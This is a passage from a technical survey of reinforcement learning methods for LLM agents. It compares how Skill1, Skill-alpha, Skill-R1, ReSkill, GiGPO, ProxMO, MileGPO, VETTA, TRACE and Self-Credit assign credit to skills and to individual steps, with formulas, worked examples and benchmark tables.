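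Rewarding improvement suits a series in which only the final result matters, but it would be a poor choice for a chain of different tasks. The undiscounted return for task 1 would be $r^1 + (r^2 - r^1) = r^2$, so the agent could leave the first user's task unfinished without losing reward, as long as it did well on the second.

### Comparing a new skill with the library

Returns of this kind credit everything the agent did earlier. To reward a specific skill, the training program needs an estimate of that skill's value. In Skill1, Shi and colleagues estimate this value from past success rates. The agent searches a permanent skill library before each task and writes a new skill afterwards.

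A search returns five candidate skills. The agent ranks them, and the skill it ranks first goes into its prompt. After the attempt, the program updates a running success average $U(s)$ for every skill $s$ that the search returned:

$$U(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha\, r$$

where $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The reward for writing the new skill is

$$R^{\text{new}} = r - \max_s U(s)$$

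where the maximum is over the five candidates, before the update. Suppose the best candidate has an average of 0.80 and another has 0.50. The agent uses the best one and succeeds. Its new skill earns 1 − 0.80 = +0.20, and the two averages rise to 0.81 and 0.525. Had the agent failed, the new skill would have earned −0.80 and the averages would have fallen to 0.76 and 0.475. The program stores new skills only after successful attempts.

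The skill at 0.50 gains from a success in which the agent didn't use it. Shi and colleagues justify this by treating retrieval as evidence that a skill is relevant to the type of task. But the average then measures how often the agent succeeds when a skill is retrieved, which depends heavily on how easy the tasks are. In the earlier comparison by Guo and colleagues, a running average would have credited the skills with the full 94.6% success rate, not the small gain over working without them. Skill1 also rewards the agent for ranking candidates by their averages, so a useless skill retrieved mainly on easy tasks can end up at the top.

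A more basic limitation is that the reward for writing a skill is only a stand-in for the skill's future usefulness. The agent writes the skill after the result of the attempt is fixed, so a precise lesson and an empty one both earn +0.20 after the same successful attempt.

The whole reward is thus independent of the text it scores, when only the baseline should be. The update averages to zero over all the skills the agent might have written after a given attempt, apart from side effects such as GRPO's division by length. In principle, therefore, the agent can't learn from this reward which lessons are worth writing down.

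Skill1 nevertheless solved 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three training seeds, compared with 94.9% for the best earlier system. Shi and colleagues also trained versions of it with parts removed.

| Version of Skill1 | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| complete | 97.5 |
| no reward for writing skills | 94.9 |
| no reward for ranking skills | 94.0 |
| neither of these rewards | 90.2 |
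| raw records stored in place of written skills | 92.4 |
| no learned selection | 91.8 |
| no library | 80.9 |

The library accounts for most of the gain. Removing the reward for writing lowers the score by 2.6 points, or by 3.8 if the ranking reward has already been removed. Both drops are larger than the complete system's variation between seeds. Since this reward can't directly favour better texts, the benefit may have come from a side effect, such as a change in the length of the skills, or from variation between runs of the reduced versions.

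Shi and colleagues report that the average of the best retrieved skill rose to 0.91 during training, about 0.10 higher than in versions without the extra rewards. They read this as a sign that better skills were entering the library, but a more capable agent would also raise the averages of unchanged skills.

Some of the stored skills are clearly useful. One, written after a plate-heating task, records that the stove burners didn't work but the microwave did. The agent later retrieved it for a similar task and went straight to the microwave, finishing in six actions. Skill1 needs no extra rollouts to calculate its rewards, but each training step took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as in GRPO without a skill library, mainly because the library kept growing.

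### Testing each edit against the old skill

What a skill adds can be measured by running the same task with and without it. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* describes Skill-alpha, which makes this comparison for every change to a skill. It takes the idea of restarting from a saved state within one task and applies it to the skill library. Skill-alpha trains an editor, based on Qwen3-8B, that reads a skill and evidence such as records of four earlier attempts. The editor can add a section, rewrite one, merge several, delete one or leave the skill unchanged. A separate worker, GPT-4o with fixed parameters, then uses the skill.

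In each training update, the editor proposes eight edits to the same skill. The worker tries a related task once with the old skill and once with each edited version. An edit earns 1 if it scores higher than the old skill and 0 otherwise. A proposal to leave the skill unchanged earns 1 only if no other proposal beats the old skill. The researchers call this the rollback reward.

If tasks are pass/fail, an edit earns the reward when the old skill fails and the edited one succeeds. With success rates of $\beta_0$ for the old skill and $\beta$ for the edited one, the probability of this is $(1-\beta_0)\beta$. The training tasks for two of the three benchmarks came from earlier failures or partial successes, so a low $\beta_0$, such as 0.2, is a reasonable assumption.

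| Proposal | Worker's success rate | Chance of earning the reward |
|---|---|---|
| helpful edit | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| edit with no effect | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| harmful edit | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| no change, when the other seven edits have no effect | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| no change, when the other seven edits are helpful | 0.2 | 0.22 |

A useless edit still earns the reward 16% of the time, because the worker happens to fail with the old skill and succeed with the new one. But GRPO compares the proposals in a group, and over many groups a useless edit does worse than a helpful one. When no helpful edit is available, it also does worse than no change. So the editor learns to change the skill only when it has a helpful edit.

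The researchers tested the reward by replacing it with the worker's score under the edited skill, both with and without the option of making no change. The benchmarks cover tasks based on long documents (CL-Bench), spreadsheet work (SpreadsheetBench) and customer service (tau2-bench). GPT-4o was the worker in all of them.

| Training of the editor | CL-Bench (%) | SpreadsheetBench (%) | tau2-bench (%) |
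|---|---|---|---|
| worker without any skill | 8.6 | 18.0 | 33.3 |
| supervised training only | 3.5 | 15.5 | 44.2 |
| direct score | 3.7 | 17.0 | 46.7 |
| direct score, editor must edit | 5.1 | 19.0 | 48.3 |
| rollback reward, editor must edit | 9.6 | 22.0 | 53.3 |
| rollback reward | 10.4 | 27.5 | 55.8 |

With the direct score, the editor mostly stopped editing, and the resulting skills did worse than no skills on two benchmarks. Using the rollback reward instead raised the SpreadsheetBench result by 10.5 points, or 21 of 200 tasks. The researchers repeated the full training three times with different seeds and different test tasks for the edits, and the standard deviation of the results was less than a point on both SpreadsheetBench and tau2-bench. This is much firmer evidence than SAGE's comparison of rewards.

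For edits on pass-or-fail tasks, the rollback reward is equivalent to the direct score after filtering out groups where the old skill already worked. All eight proposals in a group share one trial of the old skill. If that trial failed, an edit gets the same reward as under the direct score, and if it succeeded, no edit can earn any reward. When the old skill already worked, an edit can at best do no damage, and the direct score mostly reinforces caution, which fits with the editor's drift towards inaction. Filtering out these groups improved every benchmark even when the editor had to edit.

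The comparison needs a lot of extra computation, because each group of eight proposals takes up to nine runs by the worker, or up to about 18,000 runs for 2,048 training situations. The reinforcement learning took 443 GPU-hours. Once trained, the editor writes skills without any test runs. The reward also measures only the immediate effect of one edit on one related task, so an edit that makes a later improvement possible can go unrewarded.

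### Comparing successive versions

Vishe, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-R1*, also trained a separate skill writer for a fixed worker, but they compared average results. The worker attempts a task several times with the current skill. The writer sees the attempts and their scores, produces a new version, and the worker tries the same task again. If the average reward with version $g$ is $\bar r_g$, the credit for attempt $i$ with that version is

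$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r_g) + \lambda(\bar r_g - \bar r_{g-1})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the improvement. If version 1 succeeded in two of eight attempts and version 2 in five of eight, the improvement is +0.375. The first term compares attempts that all used the same skill. Those differences sum to zero, and since the update changes only the writer, they cancel unless the algorithm's limit on large updates takes effect. The comparison between versions therefore provides nearly all of the training signal.

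On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require research and tool use, the trained writer brought GPT-4o-mini to 69 correct answers. A writer trained with plain GRPO reached 49, and an untrained writer with the same rounds of revision reached 51. On 100 web-navigation questions, the scores were 26, 22 and 19, in the same order. As in LaMer, the improvement happens over repeated attempts at one task, and the writer sees which attempts were correct. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a skill helps with the next task.

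He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RESKILL*, compare versions of an agent's skill set without extra rollouts. They train the agent while an outside model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, proposes a revised set of skills every five updates. GRPO already needs a group of attempts at each task, so ReSkill gives some attempts the old set and the others the new one. As results come in, it shifts more attempts towards the set that is doing better and gives older results less weight, because the agent has changed since then. At the end of the cycle, it keeps the set with the higher estimated success rate. TrackRL uses its groups in a similar way, but compares attempts with and without a skill.

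ReSkill gives no reward for writing a skill. It uses the comparison only to decide which skills to keep, but this selection had a large effect on success. With Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, the agent solved 89.8% of tasks. When the program accepted every proposal without a test, success rose at first but fell to 62.7% by the end, below the 75.3% of an agent trained with GRPO and no skills. Splitting attempts evenly between the two sets throughout training gave 73.2%, probably because half of the training was then spent on the worse set. When Qwen3-4B proposed the skills instead of Claude, the agent still solved 85.0% of tasks, so most of the gain didn't depend on Claude.

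The test doesn't require a minimum improvement, so a new set of skills that makes no difference has roughly an even chance of passing, and useless skills can enter the library by luck. The test also evaluates the whole set at once, so one good addition can get several useless ones accepted.

### What a useless skill earns

The methods differ most in how they treat a skill that the agent uses without any benefit.

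| Method | What the program measures | Extra rollouts | Does a used but useless skill earn anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE's reuse bonus | whether a later successful task called the skill | none | yes, the full bonus |
| LaMer | rewards of later attempts | none, but attempts run in sequence | a share of later successes, but no more than without it |
| MAGE | improvement on the previous attempt | none, but attempts run in sequence | nothing extra on average |
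| Skill1 | result of the attempt before the skill existed, minus the best running average | none | yes, its running average rises with every success |
| Skill-alpha | one result with the edit and one without | up to nine worker runs per group of eight | sometimes, by luck, but less than a helpful edit |
| Skill-R1 | average results of successive versions | several worker runs per version | nothing on average |
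| ReSkill | success rates of two sets of skills | none | no payment, but the skill may stay in the library |

Skill-alpha, Skill-R1 and ReSkill compare results on matched tasks, which makes it possible to distinguish a useful skill from one that merely accompanies success. Skill1 uses only records the program already has, which aren't enough to make that distinction. ReSkill shows that a matched comparison can be made without extra rollouts, but only if an outside model proposes the skills between updates, so that many attempts can share one version. In SAGE, by contrast, each attempt has its own library.

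SAGE could still use a shared comparison. With an empty library, every attempt at task 2 starts from the same text, so a few runs without functions could serve as the control for all eight. Let $\hat n$ be their average reward. The bonus for task 1 could then be

$$S\,(r^2 - \hat n)$$

where $S$ is again 1 if the agent used a function from task 1 and 0 otherwise. The factor $S$ is essential. Without it, the program would subtract the same $\hat n$ from every attempt's reward, and the group average would cancel it out. With a success rate of 0.6 without functions, a function that raises the rate to 0.7 would earn +0.10 on average, one that makes no difference would earn 0, and one that lowers it to 0.4 would earn −0.20. The reuse bonus paid +0.42, +0.36 and +0.24 for the same three functions. Attempt C would also get credit for its function despite failing task 1.

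Eight control runs per chain would add 50% to the 16 single-task attempts that SAGE already makes, and four would add 25%. None of the six newer studies trained an agent this way on chains of different tasks. The most similar method is the reuse score in Search2Skill, whose test questions take much less compute to run than AppWorld tasks.

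## Dividing one final reward among the steps of a task

Suppose an agent takes two sound steps, calls the wrong API at step 3, takes twenty more sound steps and fails, while half of the attempts in its group succeed. SAGE's version of GRPO gives all 23 steps an advantage of −0.5. Singling out the wrong call requires comparing many groups, and longer tasks require more of them.

### How the signal weakens with length

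Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, derived how quickly the need for data grows as tasks get longer. They used the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which is the update's average size divided by its standard deviation across rollouts. In their model, a task has $n$ steps, each succeeding with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 only if all of them succeed. The ratio is then proportional to $p^{n/2}$.

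The exponent follows from how rarely the reward arrives. All $n$ steps succeed together with probability $p^n$, and when they do, the update is a sum of $n$ parts, so its average is roughly proportional to $np^n$. The average of its square is roughly proportional to $n^2p^n$, so its standard deviation is about $np^{n/2}$. Dividing the average by the standard deviation leaves $p^{n/2}$.

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.9$, an agent completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and a 50-step task 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). The number of rollouts needed for a given precision grows as $1/p^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps, so the longer task needs about 68 times as many. In GRPO with groups of eight rollouts, 97% of groups on the short task would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 4% on the long one.

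The theorem assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, that every step is necessary and that the agent can't retry a step. In AppWorld, an agent can read an error message and repair its code, so one that gets 90% of its steps right will finish far more than 0.5% of 50-step tasks, and the signal will weaken more slowly. The proof also leaves out the baseline, but when success is rare the baseline is close to zero and makes little difference.

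If the reward is the fraction of steps completed and every step shares it, the ratio falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, under some further conditions on how the steps depend on each other. Going from 10 steps to 50 then takes five times as many rollouts, instead of 68 times as many with an all-or-nothing reward. SAGE's outcome reward is closer to the first case because it is the completed fraction of the task. If each step gets its own reward, the ratio stays about constant when every step depends on all the earlier ones, and it grows as $\sqrt{n}$ when the steps are independent.

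Most environments don't provide a reward for each step, so the training program has to estimate what each one contributed.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

The estimate that takes the least compute reuses the rollouts that GRPO has already collected. For example, eight attempts at one household task start in the same room and often pass through the same situations later, and an agent that retraces its steps meets the same situation several times in one attempt. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which groups all the actions taken from the same state across attempts and compares their outcomes.

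The program first computes the usual GRPO advantage $A^E$ for each whole attempt. It then gives every step a discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for each step still to come, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Within each set of steps that share a state, it subtracts the average return to get a step advantage $A^S$. The tokens of a step receive

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

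where Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.

For example, an agent might make two attempts to buy an item on a shopping site and reach the same page of search results in both. In the first attempt, it opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In the second, it moves on to the next page of results and never finds the item. The table uses $\gamma = 0.95$ and omits the division by the standard deviation.

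| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Attempt advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attempt 1 opens the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| attempt 1 comes back and opens the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| attempt 2 moves to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

GRPO would have given both clicks in the first attempt an advantage of +0.50. GiGPO ranks them correctly, but their advantages differ only because of the discount. The wrong click still gets a large positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

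In the failed attempt with 23 steps, GiGPO can add to the penalty for the wrong call if other attempts reached the same state and chose better. The penalty on the twenty steps after it is harder to correct. If no other attempt made the same mistake, no other attempt reached the states where those steps took place. Each step is then compared only with itself, so its step advantage is zero and it still gets the whole attempt's −0.5.

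Feng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and WebShop, with eight attempts per task and three training seeds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.2% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. Removing either the attempt advantage or the step advantage clearly lowered the results. The method added about half a second to each update, which otherwise took 363 seconds.

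Both environments suit GiGPO because their states often recur. Throughout training on ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states occurred more than once in their group. When no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. In AppWorld, almost no states would probably recur, because a state there includes the databases, the variables in the Python interpreter and everything the agent has read. In task 2 of a SAGE chain, even the starting states differ, because the attempts start with different functions.

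Results comparing GiGPO with GRPO on web research are mixed. BrowseComp-Plus asks hard questions whose answers are scattered across a fixed collection of documents, and two attempts seldom read the same documents in the same order. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found GiGPO less accurate than GRPO with both a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (27.7% against 30.0%) and a 30-billion one (33.0% against 36.4%). *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found GiGPO slightly behind GRPO with an eight-billion-parameter model (26.1% against 27.7%) and ahead with a 32-billion one (38.2% against 33.3%).

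A method that falls back to GRPO should not score below it, so the lower results come from either chance or false matches. Yin and colleagues grouped states by the similarity of their text, but agents that see similar pages of search results can know very different things. Even in ALFWorld, He and colleagues found that the advantages change noticeably when the compared steps must also share the same history.

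### Looser matches and intermediate goals

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, replaced the choice between match and no match with a sliding scale. Their method, ProxMO, measures the similarity of two states by the words they share, with rare words counting for more. The baseline for a step in attempt $i$ is a weighted average of the returns in all attempts $j$ of the group, with weights

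$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\text{sim}_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $\text{sim}_{ij}$ is the similarity and $\tau = 0.1$ controls how quickly the weight falls. A state with a similarity of 0.9 counts 37% as much as an identical one, and a state with a similarity of 0.5 counts less than 1% as much.

In the published formula, the average includes the attempt's own return, which always has a similarity of 1. If the other seven attempts are all in quite different states, with a similarity of 0.3, they together carry 0.6% of the weight. The baseline then almost equals the step's own return, and the step advantage is again almost zero. ProxMO therefore helps mainly with near matches, such as two descriptions of the same room that differ in one object, although Fang and colleagues present it as a solution for steps that have no match. The formula also compares only steps with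 the same number, so an attempt that reaches a page at step 4 isn't compared with one that reaches it at step 2.

ProxMO's other change gives more weight to successes on hard tasks and less to failures on easy ones. With the settings used in training, this weight stays within about 2.3% of 1. Fang and colleagues report that removing this weighting lowered success in every category of ALFWorld task. That effect is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment and may partly reflect variation between runs. ProxMO as a whole adds 1.09% to GRPO's training time.

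Even when states are matched across attempts, the return that follows a matched state may be a poor measure of the action taken there. GraphGPO extends GiGPO's idea by merging all attempts at a task into one map of states and giving more credit to actions that lead to states fewer steps from the goal. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 54.4% of the pairs of actions taken from the same state in ALFWorld, and 72.7% in WebShop, led to states equally far from the goal and so received equal credit.

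MileGPO breaks such ties with milestones and traps, which it finds from the outcomes of the attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task succeed. Four of the eight picked up a pan, and three of those succeeded. The success rate after picking up the pan is 75%, which is 25 points above the group's average, so that state becomes a candidate milestone. A trap is a state that failed attempts visited repeatedly and successful attempts never visited. MileGPO adds credit to steps that lead towards a milestone and subtracts it from steps that lead towards a trap.

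A state can look like a milestone because the better attempts happened to pass through it. MileGPO therefore raises a candidate milestone's score if the step into it also shortened the way to the goal, or if that step did better than the alternatives from the same state. For example, if both attempts that opened the fridge succeeded, but only one of the three that opened the cupboard did, opening the fridge gets a margin of 1.00 − 0.33 = +0.67. A margin based on five attempts is very uncertain, and Qian and colleagues do not treat it as an estimate of cause and effect.

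These checks on individual steps produced most of the improvement. With milestones alone, the agent solved 89.7% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, slightly fewer than with GiGPO or GraphGPO in the same set-up. Weighting the milestones by their scores raised this to 90.9%, and adding the checks raised it to 94.6%. The table lists success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B in the three studies.

| Study | Method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
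|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| | GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | GRPO | 70.3 | 52.2 |
| | GiGPO | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| | ProxMO | 90.6 | 67.1 |
| Qian and colleagues | GiGPO | 90.2 | 76.2 |
| | GraphGPO | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| | MileGPO | 94.6 | 78.6 |

Only rows from the same study are comparable. GiGPO's WebShop score ranges from 62.3% to 76.2%, a wider spread than any gain the later methods report over it. Qian and colleagues trained for 300 updates because the earlier methods were still improving under their original settings. This probably explains part of the spread. MileGPO's lead on WebShop is also less certain than it appears, because GraphGPO's published result there is 78.65%. MileGPO needs no additional rollouts or model calls, only some processing of the map after each batch.

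### Predicting the value of each state

A critic, the second model that PPO trains, can judge a step even in a state that no other attempt visited. It predicts from the text so far how much reward the rollout will still earn. If $V(s_t)$ is its prediction before step $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward paid for that step, the step's contribution is the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

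The critic may be wrong, so PPO usually blends this change with what happened later in the rollout. The standard method, generalized advantage estimation, works backwards from the last step with

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage depends only on the critic's predictions just before and just after the step. At 1, it depends on the final outcome and the prediction before the step.

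To see the difference in the 23-step attempt, suppose the critic's estimated probability of success is 0.6 until the wrong call at step 3 and 0.2 afterwards, and the attempt fails. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantages are as follows.

| Step | Prediction before and after | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | GRPO without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
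| 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 3 (wrong call) | 0.6, 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| 22 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| 23 | 0.2, failure | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

A critic greatly reduces the penalty for the twenty steps after the mistake, which GiGPO often cannot do. But at $\lambda = 0.95$, the two sound steps before the mistake are penalized nearly as much as the mistake. A lower $\lambda$ would reduce their penalty but make the result depend more on the critic's predictions. The critic has to learn from final rewards that the mistaken call lowers the chance of success, so early in training its predictions may not show the drop at all.

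ArCHer (2024) brought this approach to language-model agents by learning the value of complete messages and using it to guide the choice of individual tokens. Feng and colleagues considered its extra value networks a drawback. In their tests, PPO did poorly with the smaller model, reaching 54.4% on ALFWorld compared with 72.8% for GRPO.

That comparison is weaker evidence against critics than it seems. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version of PPO copied the final reward to the end of every message and computed advantages within each message separately. It therefore never compared the critic's prediction before one step with its prediction before the next, which is how a critic would locate a mistake at step 3.

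VETTA does make this comparison, and it also divides credit among the tokens of a message. Its critic has two outputs, one that predicts the reward before each message and one that predicts it before each token. The program computes an advantage from each and combines them as

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\,(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \bar A_k^{\text{tok}})$$

where $k$ is the step, $j$ is the token and $\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in that step. Suppose a step has an advantage of −0.4 and its three tokens have token advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens receive −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3. The average is still −0.4, so the tokens can shift credit within the step but can't change the verdict on the step as a whole.

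Chen and colleagues trained models with all the methods themselves on Sokoban and ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. They used a three-billion-parameter vision-language model for Sokoban and Qwen2.5-7B for ScienceWorld.

| Method | Sokoban, final reward only (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | 63.8 | 40.2 |
| PPO, values for tokens | 35.4 | 40.6 |
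| PPO, values for steps | 78.1 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 52.2 |

A critic that predicts a value for each step provides most of the improvement over GRPO. Dividing the credit further among tokens adds 6.8 points on Sokoban and 1.5 on ScienceWorld. The step-level critic also did much better than GiGPO in this set-up, possibly because it can use similarities between states that never match exactly.

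With Qwen2.5-7B, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop. Chen and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO results for both benchmarks from the original GiGPO experiments, so the gaps between VETTA and those methods may partly reflect other differences in training. On each benchmark, the best baseline they trained themselves was only 1.2 points behind VETTA. The reported variation covers repeated tests of one trained model, not differences between training runs.

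Those differences could be large. In tests on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent trained only on step advantages succeeded 59.8% of the time when the critic learned both token and step values, and 68.0% when it learned only step values. The complete method reached 72.8%, but adding the token advantages without subtracting their average gave 55.0%. That 17.8-point gap suggests that the subtraction matters, but changing the critic alone shifted success by about eight points, so the exact ranking of the variants is uncertain.

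The usual objection to critics is the computation they require. VETTA reduces this by building its critic from only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld, this cut the time spent on the critic from 152 seconds per update to about 20, or from 26% of the total to 4%. Agents trained with the small critic also did slightly better on both benchmarks than those trained with the full one. Critics of this kind need neither recurring states nor known answers, so they are the most natural candidate for AppWorld, although Chen and colleagues did not test VETTA there.

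### Paying for progress towards a known answer

Developers can also reward individual steps directly, as Zeng and colleagues proposed in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (2025). Yin and colleagues list this method among those that rely on an external judge. It is difficult to choose what the judge should look for, because a step can be reasonable and still bring the agent no closer to the goal.

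Fu and colleagues compared two answers to this question on artificial mathematics problems for which they could set the length $n$ of the shortest path to the solution. In one version, a Gemini model checked whether each part of the solution was logically consistent. In the other, the model received a list of the intermediate results in a reference solution and counted how many the agent had reached. The program cut each solution into four parts and rewarded each part for the new results it added. The table lists success rates for Qwen3-1.7B after training on 400 million tokens.

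| Reward | $n = 8$ (%) | $n = 16$ (%) | $n = 24$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| final answer | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| consistency of each part | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| results reached, one number for the whole solution | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| results reached, one number for each part | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

At every problem length, rewarding consistency did worse than rewarding only the final answer. Crediting each part did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer on short problems but about twice as well on the longest ones, as the theorem predicts. This method requires a reference solution for every problem and four judge calls per attempt. An agent in AppWorld may also solve a task by a route that isn't in the reference solution. Fu and colleagues partly allow for this by counting all intermediate results as reached once the agent has the right answer.

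TRACE needs only the final answer, not the steps towards it. A frozen copy of the original model reads the rollout up to each tool call and computes the probability it would give to the correct answer at that point. If a search turns up useful evidence, the correct answer becomes easier to predict and the probability rises. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, and let $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$ be the remaining gap. The credit for the next call is

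$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

The ratio gives more reward for progress near the end. A call that lowers $-\bar\ell$ from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.41. Tao and colleagues found that training with the ratio worked somewhat better than rewarding the raw change, reaching 35.5% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus compared with 32.4%, although each figure comes from a single training run.

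A search often only lists links, and the answer becomes more likely when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore credits each call with a weighted average of the changes produced by that call and the next two, with each weight 0.8 times the previous one. If a search changes nothing and opening a page then halves the gap, opening the page produces a change of 0.69. The search receives a credit of 0.23 and opening the page receives 0.28, assuming nothing else changes.

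The program adds this credit to the GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.2. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, the useful search still gets about −0.95, so TRACE barely reduces the penalty for sound steps. TRACE has the most effect when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO alone then provides no signal and TRACE gives the search about +0.05. This fits the training curves, in which agents trained with TRACE began improving and extending their searches earlier.

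On BrowseComp-Plus, the four-billion-parameter model reached 35.6% accuracy with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO, while the 30-billion-parameter model reached 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. Across BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web benchmarks, the average gain over GRPO was 4.5 points for the smaller model and 5.6 points for the larger one. Gains in both models make chance a less likely explanation, even without repeated runs. TRACE also requires a second copy of the model to score the answer after every tool call, up to 60 times in one attempt.

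TRACE depends on short answers that the developer already knows. Tao and colleagues point out that the probability of one particular text may be a poor measure of progress when the task is a large code change. Many AppWorld tasks end with a changed database and no answer text, so TRACE would need a different measure for them.

### Letting the agent name its important steps

Yin and colleagues base credit on the agent's own summaries. Their agent works on questions that need more text than fits in its context. Whenever the text reaches about 16,000 tokens, the agent replaces it with a summary and lists the steps it identifies as decisive, usually two to five. It makes another list at the end.

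If every listed step earned reward, an agent could list them all, so the training program checks the lists against each other. It matches steps across the 16 attempts at a question by what they found. For example, two searches match if they returned mostly the same documents. For each step, the program then multiplies the attempt's GRPO advantage by a weight that depends on which attempts listed a matching step.

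| Step | Weight if the attempt succeeded | Weight if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| listed by at least two successful attempts and no failed one | 2.5 | does not occur |
| listed by at least two failed attempts and no successful one | does not occur | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| listed by both successful and failed attempts | 1 | 1 |
| listed by only one attempt | 1.5 | 1 |
| not listed | 1 | 1 |

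In a successful attempt with an advantage of +0.5, a step that several successful attempts listed gets +1.25 and an ordinary step gets +0.5. Since every weight is at least 1, the method never reduces the penalty for a sound step in a failed attempt. The twenty sound steps after the wrong call would still get the full −0.5. If all the attempts at a question fail, the weights multiply an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from that group.

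The results on BrowseComp-Plus are still strong. The fairest comparison is with SUPO, because the GRPO and GiGPO agents had no summaries. SUPO is an earlier method that trains the agent to write summaries but gives every step the same advantage.

| Method | 32 billion parameters: accuracy (%) | Steps | 8 billion parameters: accuracy (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 ± 1.4 | 13.2 | 27.7 ± 2.4 | 10.8 |
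| SUPO | 36.9 ± 4.6 | 40.8 | 32.1 ± 2.5 | 13.4 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 ± 2.1 | 39.4 | 40.6 ± 0.7 | 37.9 |

The test set has only 83 questions, so the gains over SUPO are about eight and seven questions. With the larger model, the two agents took about the same number of steps, so credit assignment is a plausible reason for the difference. With the smaller model, Self-Credit's agent took nearly three times as many steps as SUPO's, so it may have done better partly because it searched for longer. Its attempts would also take more compute. Self-Credit needs no judge, critic or additional attempts.

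Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that poorly chosen credit can be worse than none. Without the stronger penalty for steps that only failed attempts had listed, accuracy dropped to 34.9% and 26.5%, both below SUPO. Yin and colleagues observed that the smaller model then kept searching without committing to an answer. When the program applied the weights to randomly chosen steps, accuracy was 38.6% and 32.5%, about the same as with SUPO. The agent's own choices therefore seem to contain information about which steps matter.

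The rewards assigned to individual steps still reflect only correlation. The calculation treats steps as contributing independently, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation, since an agent can open a page only after a search has found it. A step may also appear in several successful attempts because the agent takes it whenever the task is already going well. To find out whether the step made the difference, the program would have to return to the moment before it and let the agent try something else.

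## Measuring a step's effect by restarting from the same point

Going back to an earlier moment gives a direct definition of a step's effect. A program restores the situation just before the step, has the agent repeat its actual action in some runs and take an alternative in others, and lets it finish the task each time. The effect is the difference in average final reward:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{actual action}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{alternative}]$$

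The rollback reward described earlier makes the same kind of comparison for an edit to a skill.

Take the failed attempt with the wrong API call at step 3. Suppose the program restores the state after step 2 and restarts sixteen times. Two of the eight runs with the original call succeed, and six of the eight with the right call do. The estimated effect is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, with a standard error of

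$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.22$$

The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.1, and even that range is a little too narrow for so few runs. If the two calls were equally good and eight of the sixteen runs succeeded, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 13% of the time.

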